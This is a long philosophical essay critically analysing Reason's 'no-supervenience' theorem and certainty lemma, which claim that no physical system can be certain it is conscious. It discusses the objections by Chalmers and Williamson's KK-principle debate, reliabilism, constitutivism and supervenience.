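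Reason resolved the contradiction in 2017 by discarding the Principle of Physicalism, and in 2019, in almost the same passage, by discarding the assumption that M is certain of p. Either choice removes the contradiction, and nothing in the lemma makes one preferable. The 2019 wording suits a theorem about physical systems better, because rejecting physicalism then depends on the separate claim that humans are self-certain.

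Reason argues that the lemma is an algorithm, and that the proof is therefore mathematics rather than philosophy. The algorithm takes any YES/NO question and determines whether a physical system with humanlike reasoning can answer it with certainty in a finite number of steps. It always returns "no". But an algorithm can be mechanical and still be wrong. A program that always returned "yes" would be just as mechanical, and to choose between the two we would have to decide whether the proof's premises are true.

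### How the machine inherits the proof

So far, a human has proved something about M, which doesn't by itself put M in any doubt. Reason allows that M might still conclude that all its processes are accurate, and might even be right.

Reason uses Assumptions 1 and 2 together to extend the doubt to M itself. Human readers, reasoning in H, have shown that M cannot prove the accuracy of any of its processes. Since H is sound and consistent, it does not also contain a valid proof that those processes are accurate. M also reasons in H (Reason says it "inherits" H), so it can prove whatever a human can, including the statement "M cannot prove the accuracy of any of its processes". The details of H therefore don't matter, because M has whatever rules make the proof convincing to a human.

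She needs this step to conclude that the machine cannot be certain from the fact that its answer might be wrong. The step also excludes machines with built-in confidence. An engineer could give the robot an extra axiom, "My lamp circuit works", and the robot could then derive that its answer is correct. Reason says such a machine is reasoning in a different system, nonH. Someone reasoning in H can always ask whether there is any reason to keep the extra axiom.

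The inheritance step concerns what M *can* deduce, but M may never have deduced it. Most people have never encountered Proof A or had any cause to work it out. Reason can reply that certainty which lasts only until someone raises the question fails Condition 1, as the certainty of Chalmers' mathematician did.

M also cannot be certain of Proof A, because the theorem covers every YES/NO question, including "Is Proof A valid?" This does not restore M's certainty, because M still cannot rule out a fault, even if it is not certain that the argument for doubt is sound. Reason makes a related point about the proof itself, which assumes that human reasoning is sound. She writes that Condition 1 forbids extra assumptions in self-certainty, but not in a proof about it.

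Consistency prevents M from having valid proofs of two contradictory statements, so M cannot validly prove in H that its processes are accurate. This would prevent M from being certain that it is conscious only if certainty required such a proof. Reason makes it a requirement by defining certainty so that M must reach a correct decision about its own evidence state. Someone who thinks that people are aware of their own experience without deciding anything about evidence states will not accept that definition, and the inheritance step gives them no new reason to accept it.

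### Doing without the Axiom of Fallibility

Reason expects some philosophers to reject the Axiom of Fallibility, and she argues that the regress survives without it. Suppose a physical process has performed some evidence function φ. M can ask:

"Is it certain that the process did not in fact perform a mapping of the form ρ?"

Reason says that if M is certain of its original answer, it must answer YES. That answer comes from a new evidence function, φ', which another physical process must perform. M can ask the same question about φ', then about φ'', and so on.

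The 2018 version is similar. Reason starts from the claim that, for any YES/NO question, at least one physical process would answer it incorrectly. She again obtains that process by reversing one that answers correctly.

This removes the axiom but keeps the idea that any process might be the wrong one, which now comes from Milestone 3. It also leaves open whether M has to *answer* the new questions. The fact that the questions never end does not show that M has to answer them all. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on forever, but you can know that it is raining without working through the series. Each statement follows from the one before, and the first does not depend on the later ones.

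Reason writes that assuming a function has been performed correctly "implies the existence of another function", which answers the question of whether it was. There is such a question at every stage, but the regress threatens M's certainty only if M needs an answer at each stage before it can be certain at the stage below. The Axiom of Fallibility made this requirement look natural, because M seemed to be holding a pebble it hadn't examined. Without the axiom, the proof needs an explicit premise that M must settle each question first.

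### Infinitely many checks

In 2016 Reason argued that no physical system can perform an endless series of checks. She defined a series of functions p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and so on, each of which examines whether the one before it was performed correctly. If a physical system performs them one after another and each takes some time dt, the series takes infinite time. If the system performs them all at once and each needs some volume dV, the series fills infinite space. Closer To Truth quotes a 2023 version of the argument in which the regress produces infinitely many distinct brain states, and "no brain could be large enough to include so many states".

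The calculation assumes that every check takes at least some fixed amount of time or space. If the first check took half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, the whole infinite series would take one second. Real processes probably cannot run arbitrarily fast, but that is an additional premise from physics.

A more serious problem is the assumption that each check needs its own process. A single column of mercury at 20°C is enough to show that the temperature is above 10°C, above 11°C, above 11.5°C, and so on without end. In her 2023 preprint, Reason grants that the same physical process could in principle generate any number of inferred states. She still holds that the regress produces an endless sequence of *processes*, and traces it to the requirement that physical processes be objective. But the number of answers alone no longer supports the calculation from dt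 and dV.

Reason had met the same difficulty in 2018, when a critic suggested that one physical process might perform infinitely many functions at once. She admitted that the detailed proof and the certainty lemma both implicitly assume a separate process for each function. She replied that M could still ask whether it can be certain that not every function in the infinite set has been performed incorrectly, and that this question starts a new regress. Yet the single process might answer that question too. The robot example suggests a simpler reply. If the robot's one circuit is stuck on YES, it will answer YES to every question in the series, including any added later, so none of those answers will show that the circuit works.

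The 2019 paper makes the stronger claim that the questions M would have to answer are "more than countably infinite". A collection is countably infinite if its members can be matched one to one with the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Reason argues from a countable list of processes, L1, and a matching list of the functions they perform, L2. She asks whether at least one process in L1 is not of type R. The function that answers this question, φ<sub>omega</sub>, is not on L2, because every function on L2 checks just one earlier function.

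This does not follow. Putting φ<sub>omega</sub> at the top of L2 and moving every other entry down one place still gives a countable list. Adding a new question once for every whole number would also leave the total countable.

Reason calls her argument an example of the diagonal method, which Georg Cantor used to prove that the real numbers are uncountable. Cantor showed that *every* list of infinite decimals leaves one out, by constructing a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. But φ<sub>omega</sub> is missing from L2 only because L2 contains questions of a single form. Reason adds that for every set of functions matched with processes there is a further question outside the set, but a collection that can always grow by one need not be uncountable. The whole numbers are countable, for example, even though the numbers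 from 1 to n always leave out n + 1.

One can also prove directly that the questions are countable, if they are questions someone could write down. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 strings of one character, 729 of two and 19,683 of three. The number of strings of each length is finite, so one can list them all in order of length, and alphabetically within each length. Every question in English appears somewhere on that list, including φ<sub>omega</sub>'s. Reason herself noted in 2018 that the set of YES/NO questions in English is recursively enumerable, meaning that a computer program could list them one by one. Any such set is countable.

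Proof A does not need the claim that there are uncountably many questions. In the 2017 preprint, Reason reaches the same conclusion from the same milestones and couplet, but says only that the number of questions is "at least countably infinite".

The proof does not depend on the claim about infinite time and space either. Suppose a robot could complete infinitely many checks in a second, and every one came back YES. A fault that left every circuit stuck on YES would light the same lamps, so the robot would be no closer to certainty than it was with one lamp. Using a single circuit for all the checks would not help either. In both cases, a faulty system could have given the same answers, and the proof depends on the premise that nobody can be certain of such answers.

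## Whether certainty requires checking the process that produced it

To be absolutely certain that it is noon, a man who looks at his kitchen clock also has to make sure that the clock is right. Reason's regress extends this requirement to thinking. The requirement, which can be called the checking premise, is that to be certain of p, a system must also establish that the process behind its answer works. This is easy to accept for the clock, because the man can compare it with his phone, but harder to assess for thinking, because nobody has a second mind to compare with the first.

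Reason does not list the checking premise among her assumptions. She tries to derive it, in an argument that she calls the certainty lemma.

### The certainty lemma line by line

In her 2019 paper, Reason gives the lemma in prose. M is a physical system that reasons as humans do, and the argument has nine lines:

1. Suppose that M is certain of some proposition p.
2. By the Principle of Physicalism, some physical process X determines M's answer about p.
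3. By the Axiom of Fallibility, M can deduce that X may be fallible.
4. M can deduce that if X is fallible, its evidence state for p may be incorrect, and that in this case it cannot be certain of p.
5. So M cannot be certain of p unless it is also able to establish that X works.
6. By the Principle of Physicalism, this ability supervenes on some physical process X\*.
7. X\* cannot be X, because M relies on X\* to ensure that X works. So X\* is a new process, X'.
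8. Lines 3 to 7 apply to X' too, which calls for another process X'', and so on without end.
9. So M is not certain of p.

Lines 3 and 4 concern what might go wrong, and line 5 introduces the checking premise by stating what M must be able to do about it.

Whether line 5 follows depends on what "may be fallible" means. If it means that X is the kind of thing that can fail, line 3 is true of every physical process, including those that work properly. But line 4 is then doubtful, because a process that could have failed may have worked and given M excellent evidence for p. If it means that, for all M knows, X has failed, line 4 is hard to deny. The whole dispute is then about line 3, because a system that really was certain of p might be able to rule out such a failure.

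Reason's definition of certainty obscures this gap because it combines two requirements. There must be no epistemically available world in which M's evidence state is wrong, and M must be able to decide that there is none. The second requirement is already a form of the checking premise. Her 2016 definition goes further and counts M as certain of a proposition if M can determine that it is "certainly true". If determining something means becoming certain of it, then this definition requires M to be certain that it is certain, and so on, even without a premise about physical processes.

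Line 7 has a smaller fault, which is easier to repair than the one in line 5. Reason concludes from line 7 that X depends on X\*, but only M's confidence in X does. Similarly, a thermometer does not depend on the inspector who tests it. She can repair this by pointing out that a faulty process might approve itself, as the circuit stuck on YES would.

### Chalmers' two objections

David Chalmers sent Reason two objections, both to line 5. The first is that M may not need to establish that X works, because its evidence may be different when X works and when X fails. A woman in a dreamless sleep cannot tell that she is asleep, but it doesn't follow that she cannot tell that she is awake when she is. Only when she is awake does she have experiences, and if those experiences are part of her evidence, she has ruled out the case in which she is in a dreamless sleep.

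Reason replies that M must still evaluate this extra evidence. M has to answer the question "Does this other, different evidence demonstrate the truth of some proposition?", and answering it requires a new evidence function, which some physical process must perform. Her 2018 article makes the same reply, but the question there is whether the additional evidence exists at all.

A physicalist can agree that using evidence requires a process. But the regress continues only if M must check that process before relying on it, and Chalmers' objection was that M need not check the first process, so the reply assumes what he disputes. The reply does succeed against a weaker objection, in which M cites the extra evidence to itself as a reason for trusting X. M would then be checking X, and Reason could fairly ask what makes that check trustworthy.

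The disagreement is clearer in Reason's notation, where E is the presence or absence of evidence, K is M's evidence state, and X turns E into K. She also assumes that the evidence is perfectly correlated with the truth, so that E = 1 only when the proposition is true. If M has both E = 1 and K = YES, then the proposition is true and X has given the right answer on this occasion, so what M has rules out X having just failed. If M has only K, it is like the robot with the green lamp, whose lamp could be lit either way.

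Reason therefore requires M's evidence to consist only of the outputs of its processes. This assumption is natural for the robot, which we imagine reading its own lamp, but less natural for a person in pain, who seems to have the pain itself as well as a report of it. Reason could answer that the pain can affect a physical system's conclusions only through some process, which might break. But that explains how the pain produces a conclusion without settling whether the pain is part of the person's evidence.

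Chalmers' second objection is that being certain of p requires certainty about p alone, not about an infinite series of other propositions. Reason replies that the certainty lemma proves such a series is required, so she is not assuming it. She gives the same reply to critics who accuse her of infinitism, the view that justification requires an endless chain of reasons.

She is right that the infinity is a result, but Chalmers' complaint is about line 5, which produces the infinite series by applying to each process in turn. Suppose a club requires everyone who signs a form to have a witness, and every witness to sign a form of their own. The rule does not mention infinity, yet nobody can comply without an endless supply of witnesses, so anyone who objects to needing that supply is objecting to the rule.

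In 2018 Reason claimed that the series follows from just three assumptions: humanlike reasoning, the Principle of Physicalism and the Axiom of Fallibility. But these assumptions allow a case in which the series does not arise. M could reason as well as a human, run entirely on physical processes, and be unable to be certain about any process it has not examined, yet still have evidence for p that excludes every case in which p is false. To rule this out, Reason has to add that M cannot be certain of p without also being certain about X.

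Reason's 2023 preprint contains a similar gap. She starts from the premise that nobody can assume a priori, meaning without investigation, that a physical process is reliable, and infers that its accuracy must be established empirically. But it might not be established at all. Nobody can know a priori whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, and it does not follow that anyone has to find out.

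David Papineau objected, as Reason reports in the same preprint, that people know they are conscious without solving her puzzle about ruling out a dreamless sleep, and that most would never think of it. Reason grants this, but says that their self-awareness would then depend on their not considering the puzzle, and would collapse once they did. This would follow if the puzzle gave them a reason for doubt. Chalmers' mathematician has such a reason, because he has learned that he in particular may have taken a drug. But someone who reads that physical processes can fail has learned nothing new about her own brain. If that general possibility destroys certainty, then she was never certain, because the possibility was there before she read about it.

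### Knowing that one knows

Philosophers have long debated a principle that resembles the checking premise. The KK principle states that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. With K for "one knows that", it is written:

Kp → KKp

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. He did so in 1962, in one of the first logics of knowledge. He meant a demanding kind of knowledge, based on evidence so conclusive that nothing the person learned later would give them reason to change their mind.

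Timothy Williamson argued against the principle in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). In his example, Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can't see well enough to judge its height to the nearest inch, so whatever the tree's height, he does not know that it isn't one inch shorter. He is aware of this limitation.

Mr Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this. But if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it wasn't 0 inches tall. So he can deduce that it is not 1 inch tall. By the same reasoning it is not 2 inches tall, or 3, and after 666 steps he "knows" that the tree is not 666 inches tall, when in fact it is. Williamson concluded that the KK principle is the false premise.

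Several philosophers have instead faulted other parts of Williamson's argument. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, argue that Williamson treats different forms of knowledge as one. Michael Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, similarly argues that the margin for error applies to what someone learns from an inexact observation, not to everything that person knows. After the first step, Mr Magoo is reasoning about his own knowledge, so the limits of his eyesight may not apply. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) finds an ambiguity in Williamson's key premise. Ramachandran (2012), in *The KK-principle, margins for error, and safety*, rejects three arguments that the principle fails even in the most favourable circumstances, and thinks it should hold in those circumstances.

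Citing Williamson therefore cannot dismiss the checking premise. His example concerns inexact perception, whereas Reason's certainty allows no error at all and is closer to what Hintikka had in mind. But even if the KK principle were true of certainty, it would not produce Reason's regress. Someone who knows p would then also know that they know it, and know that too, without end, but they would not need to acquire this further knowledge first. They might get all of it by knowing p. Reason's lemma requires M to have the further knowledge before it can be certain of p.

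Williamson's related argument about mental states bears more directly on Caplain. He describes someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she cannot tell one moment from the next. Shortly before she stops feeling cold, she still feels cold but is not in a position to know it. If people wake up just as gradually, there may be moments when someone is conscious and cannot yet know it. This would refute Caplain's claim that a conscious being can always know that it is having a conscious impression, but not Reason's weaker claim that at least some conscious beings can be certain of it.

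### Reliable processes and easy knowledge

Externalists about justification reject the checking premise for ordinary knowledge. They hold that facts the believer is unaware of can justify a belief. The best-known version is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if reliable cognitive processes produced it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Evidentialists hold instead that a belief is justified to the degree that it fits the person's evidence.

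For a reliabilist, the process that produces a belief has to be reliable, but the believer does not have to know that it is. *The KK Principle* notes that she does have to know this in order to know that she knows. So a robot with a working lamp circuit could know that it is conscious without knowing that it knows.

Reason can reply that she is concerned with certainty, which under her Condition 1 must not depend on additional assumptions. But depending on a fact is different from assuming it. A child who adds 7 and 5 depends on healthy neurons, but her reasons for answering 12 include no statement about neurons. Likewise, if M's process works, M depends on that fact but need not have assumed it.

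Condition 1 also requires certainty "beyond any possibility of error". If this means that the process could not have failed, no amount of checking would help, because every physical process can fail. Reason could then argue without a regress that no physical process provides certainty, but her opponents would ask why anyone should think that human self-certainty meets this standard. If the condition means only that M's evidence leaves no room for error, an externalist can say that the evidence leaves none when the process works, as Chalmers suggested.

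Externalism faces a problem, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she doesn't know that. When she sees that it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Every step uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to allow her to know the conclusion. But she has only checked the gauge against its own readings, and a broken gauge would have seemed just as accurate.

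To prevent such "easy knowledge", Stewart Cohen considered the KR principle, that someone can gain knowledge from a source only if they know it is reliable. This doesn't block Roxanne's reasoning, since she might gain knowledge from the gauge and learn that it is reliable at the same time. To block it, the principle has to require that she know the gauge is reliable *before* she can learn anything from it. Jackson, in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, similarly argues that the dispute is about epistemic priority, or what must come first, and that Cohen is mistaken to focus on knowing one's faculties to be reliable.

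The checking premise is this strengthened principle with certainty in place of knowledge. It has some support, because many people feel that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. But the strengthened principle leads to an ancient sceptical puzzle called the problem of the criterion. Under this principle, a person can learn from a source only if they already know that it is reliable. To find that out, they must first know that some of its results are true, which also requires a source. Since people have a limited number of sources, they would end up arguing in a circle and know nothing.

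This puzzle doesn't mention physical processes, so it applies to an immaterial mind as much as to a brain. Most philosophers avoid it by rejecting the strengthened principle and accepting some easy knowledge. Reason would have to explain why the principle holds for certainty when it would rule out so much knowledge, and why it applies only to physical thinkers. She answers the second question with her exemption for processes that are only subjectively real, which she asserts without proof.

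### Foundations and coherence

The traditional regress problem, which the Münchhausen trilemma sums up, is about reasons for belief. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from others, and they often give "I am conscious" as an example. Infinitists accept an endless chain of reasons. Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as parts of a whole system.

Because Reason's regress is about processes, a foundationalist cannot end it simply by saying that "I am conscious" needs no further reason. The foundationalist must also say that the source of that belief needs no prior check, or that people know without inference that introspection is reliable. Some critics told Reason that her proof works only for foundationalists. She replied that this was mainly a criticism of Caplain's traditional philosophical language, and that her theorem does not assume that anyone is certain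 of anything. That is true of the theorem, but her conclusion about humans does need a foundation, meaning a certainty that rests on no other assumptions.

Reason describes coherentism as the view that a large ensemble of processes might be reliable even if the individual processes are not. She gives three replies. First, one can apply her proof to every process in the ensemble at once. Second, one can treat the ensemble as a single process, which then needs a check. Third, nobody can prove coherentism, so M would have to adopt it as an extra axiom, but M's way of reasoning always lets it ask whether there is any reason to keep that axiom.

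The first two replies are effective against the doctrine she describes. A hundred clocks that agree are better evidence than one, but someone may have set them all wrong. But coherentists usually claim that a whole system of beliefs becomes justified at once when it is coherent enough. They would reject the order of dependence in line 7, where X' supports X and X cannot support X'. Even so, coherence will not provide absolute certainty, because a novel can be perfectly coherent and false.

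The third reply can be used against Reason's own proof. If M must drop any principle that it can't prove, it must also drop the checking premise, unless the lemma has proved it. But the lemma assumes this premise, that M cannot be certain of p while X remains unchecked, in order to reach line 5. Without the premise, the regress does not begin.

### Whether the Axiom of Fallibility covers a thinker's own processes

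Line 3 applies the Axiom of Fallibility to X, the process that M uses. But Reason states the axiom for an *arbitrarily selected* process whose properties nobody has ascertained. In the outline at the start of the 2019 paper, she gives "Is this process randomly selected?" as an example of the question that M must ask. M's own process does not appear to be randomly selected, because evolution, an engineer or years of practice selected it.

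In mathematics, "arbitrary" can also mean "any", so a proof that begins "let n be an arbitrary whole number" covers every whole number. On this reading the axiom does cover X, but only while nobody has found out anything relevant about X. Suppose that one in a hundred calculators from a factory is faulty. A new calculator has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, but the chance is much smaller once it has correctly answered 500 varied sums, because most faulty calculators would have made a mistake by then.

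Reason can reply that somebody had to check those sums by other means, which M cannot do for all its own processes, and that 500 successes do not reduce the chance of a fault to zero. Both are good replies if the question is whether M can be absolutely certain that X works properly.

M does not need to establish that much, though. Reason counts a process as failing only on occasions when it gives the wrong output. The lemma supposes that M is certain of p, so if M can also tell that X answered YES, it can deduce that X was right this time. M then knows enough about X to exclude a failure on this occasion, but not enough to show that X is healthy, since a circuit stuck on YES might also have been right. To apply the axiom at line 3, Reason has to rule this deduction out.

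She has a reason to do so, because M would be using X's answer to check X, just as Roxanne used her gauge to check the gauge itself. But the rule against this is the strengthened principle again, and the example of the pebble in the bag doesn't support it. The example shows only that people cannot know the colour of something they haven't looked at.

In 2018 Reason restated the axiom without its restrictions, as the claim that any given process may perform a given function correctly or incorrectly, and that knowing which requires determining something about the process. This version clearly covers X. It still concerns only what M knows about the process, and line 5 does not follow from it without the checking premise.

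### Applying the theorem to itself

If the theorem is true, no physical reasoner can be certain of it. This is awkward but not contradictory, because people can have good grounds for believing a true claim without being certain of it.

M also makes its deductions at lines 3 and 4 through physical processes that it cannot certify. Those deductions can still cast doubt on p, because it takes less to undermine certainty than to establish it. A man who is certain that he locked the front door stops being certain when his son says he thinks he saw it open, even if the son is often wrong. Likewise, M does not have to be certain of the argument for doubt, as long as it cannot dismiss that argument. But the argument must give M a reason for doubt, and if line 5 is invalid, a good reasoner who looked closely could dismiss the argument.

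Human readers are not much better off. Reason acknowledges that they must assume that they can use classical logic soundly and that it is the right logic here, rather than one that tolerates contradictions or one designed for quantum mechanics. She suspects that nobody can formalise the judgement that it is the right logic. Translating the proof into a formal system would not remove every assumption either. Reason argues that the belief that every valid informal proof has a formal version is a form of the Church–Turing thesis, and that nobody can prove this thesis. The thesis says roughly that a machine can carry out any procedure that a person can follow by rote.

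If a reader were absolutely certain of the theorem anyway, it would imply that the reader is not a purely physical system, whether or not the reader is conscious. This is not Reason's argument, and her proof requires only that its premises be true and its steps valid, not that anyone be certain of it.

In her 2023 preprint, Reason lets M rely on its own use of modal logic, so that M does not have to question its grasp of logical truths. She says this assumption is not really necessary, because without it every proposition would be undecidable for M, and M could not be self-certain anyway. The concession to her opponents is fair, since she is trying to show that M fails even with the extra help. But M's logical reasoning is as physical as its introspection, and the circuits that perform it can break just as easily. She separates the two by subject matter, because logical truths are necessary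 and "I am not currently in a dreamless sleep" is a matter of fact. However, the checking premise concerns the processes that produce the answers, and a broken logic circuit can get a necessary truth wrong.

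## What supervenience does and does not imply about self-knowledge

M can check the process behind its answer only if there is such a process. Reason infers that there is one from the Principle of Physicalism, which she says requires a physical process to perform each evidence function. But as she states it, the principle is only that mental processes supervene on physical ones, and something can supervene on the physical without any physical process performing it.

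### Fixed by the physical or carried out by it

Reason takes her definition of supervenience from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Applied to minds, it means there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The more formal version in *Emergence* (2012) likewise only compares objects with one another and does not refer to processes, functions or answers.

The average height of a school class, for example, supervenes on the heights of the pupils. When a pupil grows, the average rises at once without anything calculating it, and it cannot be wrong. A teacher who measures the pupils and calculates the average can make a mistake. Supervenience requires only that self-knowledge depend on the brain as the average depends on the heights, but Reason's proof works only if self-knowledge is like the teacher's figure, the result of a process that can go wrong.

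To get from one to the other, she needs four further claims:

1. Being certain that one is conscious means answering a question, so that a fact leads to a separate state that stands for the answer.
2. A particular physical process carries this out.
3. That process, or a faulty substitute for it, could have produced the same answer if the fact had been different.
4. Any further piece of self-knowledge, such as knowing that the process works, needs a further process.

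Something can fit the definition of a function without anyone performing anything. For instance, no process carries out the function that maps the population of London to the population of the United Kingdom's capital, and it cannot break down, because London is the capital. Claim 1 is therefore less safe than it looks from Reason's Milestone 1, which states that any mental process equivalent to correctly answering a question fits the definition of a function.

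Supervenience does not imply claim 2 either, since a mental state might depend on the condition of the whole brain rather than on one process within it. Nor does it imply claim 4, since different properties can supervene on the same facts, as the class's average height, range of heights and tallest pupil's height all supervene on the same set of heights. The certainty lemma does include an argument that M needs a new process for each check, but that argument is based on what M may rely on, not on supervenience.

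On claim 3, supervenience limits the ways M could be wrong. If it holds, anything physically identical to a conscious person is also conscious, so a system that wrongly judges itself conscious must differ physically from one that judges correctly. M may be unable to tell which it is, but that difficulty comes from treating its judgment as a circuit's report on a separate fact.

The four claims don't imply supervenience. A dualist could hold that brain processes produce a person's answer to every question they consider, and that two people with identical brains might still have different experiences. So if Reason proved that no fallible physical process can produce self-certainty, a physicalist who believed in self-certainty could keep supervenience and reject one of the four claims.

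In her 2023 preprint, Reason defines physicalism differently. A theory is physicalist if, according to it, every subjective process Ψ implies the reality of some real process Φ:

Ψ ⊃ Φ

This guarantees a physical process, but it isn't supervenience, because the dualist with the two identical brains could accept it. It also leaves open what the physical process does. A process can always accompany an activity without carrying it out, as the players' heartbeats accompany an orchestra's performance.

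### When the experience and the judgement are one state

The clearest test is a case in which being conscious and judging that one is conscious are the same physical state. Reason (2019) allows for this, writing that the truth value T may be a physical state of M, and even the same state as the evidence state K. She thinks M still needs a process, because K<sub>T</sub> and nonK<sub>T</sub> are different states and something has to determine which one M enters.

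Suppose, however implausibly, that for the robot with the green lamp, being conscious just consists in having its lamp lit. The lit lamp is also the robot's YES answer. The switch for the lamp can fail, leaving the robot unconscious when its designers wanted it to be conscious, but the robot's answer can no longer be wrong. This rules out four of the eight arrangements counted earlier, those in which the robot was conscious with a dark lamp or unconscious with a lit one.

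Milestone 3 fails here too, because when the fact and the answer are the same state, there is nowhere to put the component that would reverse the process. All that remains of the process P is whatever makes the robot conscious. This can fail, just as a person can fail to wake up, but failing to wake up does not by itself give someone the mistaken belief that she is awake.

It is hard to believe that an experience and the judgement that one is having it are identical in living creatures, since a mouse can presumably feel pain without judging that it does. A partial overlap is more plausible. If the judgement "I am conscious" contains an experience as one of its parts, nobody can make the judgement without having an experience, so a YES cannot be mistaken.

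Suppose someone writes "There is red paint on this card" in red paint. That piece of writing guarantees its own truth because it consists of red paint, although the same words in blue ink on a plain card would be false. Similarly, a program without experiences could print "I am conscious", but it would not be in the same state as a person whose judgement that they are conscious contains an experience.

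### Constitutivism and acquaintance

Constitutivism, which Reason discusses in connection with the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, is the view that a person's awareness of a mental state can consist partly of that state itself. The contrasting view is that people observe their own minds roughly as they observe trees, where light has to carry information from the tree to the eye and may be distorted on the way. In Reason's terms, constitutivists hold that the evidence state for "Am I certainly conscious?" overlaps, wholly or partly, with the physical basis of consciousness.

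Bertrand Russell made famous the related idea of acquaintance, which is direct awareness of something, without inferring it from anything else. In her 2016 paper, Reason considers the idea that acquaintance makes people certain they are conscious, without any intermediate process. She argues that no physical system can have acquaintance, or that if one can, its acquaintance cannot influence what it does.

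Constitutivism lets a physicalist deny both. If an experience is a neural state and the judgement contains it, no process stands between the two, and the neural state can affect speech and behaviour as other neural states do. At best, though, this protects the judgement while it is being made, not later memories or reports of it. Saying "I am conscious" aloud takes nerves and muscles, and a person talking in her sleep might say it while having no experience.

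Reason replies that the overlap doesn't help M unless M knows about it. In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Reason grants that if the answer X is identical with consciousness itself, then X = YES guarantees that M is conscious. But M can use this guarantee only if it is certain of the identity. In the 2019 version, M must answer YES to "Is the evidence state for consciousness physically identical with consciousness itself?", and answering that question requires another process.

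This reply has some force, because someone can doubt an identity even when it is necessarily true. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus. An ancient astronomer who was sure he was looking at the evening star could still wonder whether it was the morning star, even though it could not have been anything else. Similarly, M might be in a state that cannot be wrong, yet not know enough to rule out that it is wrong. A constitutivist who says only that error is impossible has shown that it is metaphysically impossible, but to be certain, M must rule out error on its evidence.

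But M may not need the identity as a premise. On the constitutivist's account, the overlap explains how an experience can be among M's evidence, as Chalmers' first objection requires. In the card example, a reader who could make out only the shapes of the letters could not tell the red writing from the blue. Reason treats M as this kind of reader, who has the word YES and has to find out which paint it is written in. The constitutivist says that M has the paint too, meaning that the experience itself is among M's evidence.

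Reason's own view of humans also makes the requirement hard to defend. She holds that healthy people are self-certain now. Yet very few of them have any opinion about what their evidence states are identical with. If people can be certain without settling this, a physicalist can ask why M cannot. Reason warns readers against assuming that physical systems share the properties of their own consciousness, which is a fair warning to anyone who argues that M must be self-certain because humans are. But physicalists believe that humans are physical systems, and a proof meant to refute them can't reject their account of self-certainty by assuming that humans are something else.

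None of this proves constitutivism. Every state overlaps with itself, including a robot's battery charge, but that doesn't mean the robot knows how full its battery is. The constitutivist still has to explain what makes an overlapping state a judgement that M can reason with. So Reason's argument is a real challenge to physicalists who believe in self-certainty, since they can't treat that certainty as one more internal measurement.

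### Whether the regress also applies to souls

In 2016 Reason accepted that her regress applies to any process between consciousness and the answer, so it would apply to an immaterial soul as much as to a brain. In 2019 she replied that there is a fact to check only if the process is objectively real.

Reason's definitions changed along with the reply. In 2016, she defined a physical process as any concrete entity in the real world that can evolve in time. In 2019, she instead required it to have "an objective existence". She said she had not tried to spell out what this means, but she offered two accounts. On the first, a process is objective if different observers' measurements of it convert into one another by fixed rules, as they do in relativity. On the second, its properties exist independently of the subjective states that record them. In 2023, she defined a real process as one whose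 existence two observers can both correctly confirm.

These definitions give different results in the case that matters most. Suppose a physicalist says that a person's pain is a certain pattern of brain activity, and that her awareness of the pain contains that pattern. Two neurologists with scanners could both detect the pattern, so it is real by the 2023 definition. But it is part of the subjective state that records it, so it does not exist independently of that state. By the 2019 definition, it would therefore not be a physical process, and that definition alone would make the physicalist's theory false.

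If objectivity means only that several observers can detect the process, the physicalist's theory survives, but the definition no longer produces a regress. The neurologists have to check the pattern from outside, but this does not show that the patient has to. Yet Reason traces the contradiction in her 2023 proof to objectivity.

The 2019 definition also covers more than most physicalists or dualists would expect. A traditional soul exists whether or not anyone records its properties, and its thoughts change over time, so it would count as a physical system and the theorem would apply to it. Under the 2023 definition, it would count as subjective if nobody else could observe it. *The 'No-Supervenience' Theorem and its Implications for Theories of Consciousness* (2024) describes the theorem's scope better in its abstract, which states that no fully self-aware system can entirely supervene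 on an "objectively observable" one.

Self-certainty is by definition the capacity to *verify* that one is conscious, so there is a right answer even for a subjective process. Reason's exemption for subjective processes therefore works only if they cannot get that answer wrong.

Something then has to explain why they cannot. One explanation is that the experience and the answer are so closely joined that nothing between them can fail. Constitutivists say the same about brain states, so Reason would have to show that a subjective process can be joined to its answer in this way but a brain state cannot. She defines the two as different categories, but does not separately argue that they differ in this respect.

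### Conscious wholes and their physical parts

Reason and Shah's 2021 paper applies the theorem to wholes and parts. A microstate specifies the condition of every small part of a system, and a macrostate describes the system as a whole. For example, a traffic jam is a macrostate of the cars on a road. The jam can drift backwards while every car in it moves forwards, yet the positions and speeds of the cars completely determine where the jam is.

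Neuroscientists often assume that consciousness emerges from the brain. According to Closer To Truth, Reason and Shah object that consciousness is "essentially non-measurable", whereas every proven example of an emergent property can be measured. They conclude that conscious macrostates neither emerge from physical systems nor supervene on physical microstates.

On Butterfield's usage, showing that consciousness is not emergent would not show that it fails to supervene. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with, say, the behaviour of a system's parts, and he argues that it can occur with or without supervenience. The traffic jam is an example with supervenience. His example without it is quantum entanglement, in which the states of the separate particles do not fix the state of the pair. *Emergence* lists another usage, on which a property is emergent *because*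 the properties of the parts do not fix it. On that usage, a property of the brain that failed to supervene on the brain's parts would be a model case of emergence.

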